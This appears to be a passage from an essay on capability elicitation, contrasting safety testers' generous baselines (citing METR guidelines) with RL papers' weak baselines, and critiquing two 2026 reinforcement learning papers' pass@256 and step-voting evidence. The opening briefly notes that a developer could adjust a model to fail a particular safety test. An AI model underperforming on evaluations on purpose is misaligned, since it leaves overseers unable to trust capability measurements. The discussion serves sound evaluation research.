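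For a safety tester, the dangerous mistake is scoring a model too low. METR's guidelines recommend testing generously because someone could steal a model and fine-tune it, millions of users may find prompts the tester missed, and a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular test. Under the guidelines, a researcher's decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score.

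Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself. Whether this teaches the skill or elicits it matters less to a safety tester, because someone who stole the model could fine-tune it the same way.

RL researchers have the opposite incentive, because a low base score makes their reported gain larger. They can underestimate the base model without acting in bad faith, since improving its prompt is extra work that can only make the paper less impressive. Chandak and colleagues' audit suggests how often researchers skip that work.

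Researchers in the two fields can interpret the same score in opposite ways. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning has brought out much more of the capability that was easy to elicit. On that view, a trained model's score is an estimate of what its base model could already do, whereas an RL paper would report the rise in score as something the training added.

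The argument for generous baselines is that a claim of new ability implies that no permitted prompt would have let the base model solve the same problems. One such prompt refutes the claim. The strongest objection is that the search for such a prompt never ends, so no gain could ever be established. Fixing E and B before the search mostly answers this objection, because the claim then has to survive only a stated amount of effort.

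The argument for default-use baselines is that they reflect what people get from a model in practice. Hardly any user will search for an opening that elicits better answers or sample 256 answers, so a model that needs neither is more useful even if all of its ability was latent. But a raw base model has no default use, so the baseline depends on which template the evaluator picked. A fairer baseline would be what a competent user could get from the checkpoint in an afternoon.

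A baseline that uses the base model with its default setup suits claims that RL made an ability more convenient to use. Claims that RL added a new ability need a more generous baseline, in which the base model is given a good chance to show that ability. RL papers claiming a new ability could borrow a practice from METR, which asks evaluators in its guidelines to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to improve the base model's score.

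### Curriculum training and the 256-attempt boundary

Two papers from 2026 say that reinforcement learning took models beyond what they could do before, and both allowed the starting model many attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aim to make GRPO useful on questions that the model gets wrong every time. They repeat three steps for three rounds:

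1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solves.
2. Fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem 256 times, the trained model solved 226. It also failed 38 that the starting model had solved.

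The baselines are the weak point because the paper doesn't state its template, temperature or token limit, and several starting scores are very low. The table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the five starting models without instruction tuning or similar post-training.

| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Cai and colleagues | 17.7 | 94.1 |
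| After curriculum training, Cai and colleagues | 63.9 | 95.9 |
| Untrained, Yue and colleagues | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Untrained, bare question, Wu and colleagues | 67.6 | not measured |

Other teams got higher scores from the base model than this team got from the RL-trained model, at both 1 and 256 attempts. The evaluations differ, so small differences mean little, but a 50-point difference in the base model's score is hard to explain by anything except elicitation.

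The results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 look even stranger. It scored 15.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% on AIME for an older R1-distilled model less than a fifth of its size. Perhaps the grader couldn't parse its answers, or a tight token limit cut them off, in which case some of the problems counted as unsolved were ones the model didn't have enough tokens to finish.

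The problem counts also don't fully match the published scores. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper's count is 86.

The 10.3-point lead over ordinary RLVR is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting score. But each curriculum model also learned from 60 to 103 teacher solutions that the ordinary RLVR model never saw. Testing the starting model after fine-tuning on those solutions alone would show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Without that test, the gains are new relative to 256 attempts under an unstated and probably poor setup, and some of them may come from the teacher solutions.

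### Reliable steps and unsolved problems

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner argument that a moderate improvement in each step can turn a problem the model almost never solves into one it solves regularly. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem in 0.7^5, or 17%, of attempts.

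One experiment used six models, most of them instruction-tuned, and four artificial algebra systems that pretraining was unlikely to have covered. In one system, three letters stand for the positions of three rotors, and combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The models were trained with GRPO on single-step problems only, then tested on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the success rate on these improved problems averaged 60%. Chance can't explain a jump that large, because 128 straight failures put the starting rate below roughly 2.3%.

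It is less clear whether the ability was new. By the paper's own arithmetic, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time has about a 27% chance of solving a five-step problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model counts as able to solve such a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

The prompt may also have held the models back. The grader required an exact match inside a box, and rewards on the single-step training problems began near zero and rose steeply within 100 updates. The models may have needed to learn the algebra, or they may not have understood the notation. A few solved examples in the prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Wang, Li and colleagues don't report using any.

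A scaffold could do still more without any training. The evaluator could run the starting model one step at a time, sample each step 64 times, and pass the most common answer to the next step. With a 30% success rate, the right answer would appear about 19 times. If the wrong answers were scattered, the right one would win nearly every vote, and the model would solve most five-step problems. If the model kept making the same mistake, voting would fail.

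Drawing more samples can't settle every case, because the success rates of individual steps multiply. With 20 steps at 30% each, the overall success rate is about 3 in 100 billion, so no practical number of direct attempts would find the answer, even though the model can do every step. If training made the model able to solve such problems, the ability would be new relative to direct sampling but might have been latent relative to a scaffold that votes on each step. There would be much better evidence that training had added something new if the trained model solved problems that the starting model still failed when given solved examples, separate steps and voting.
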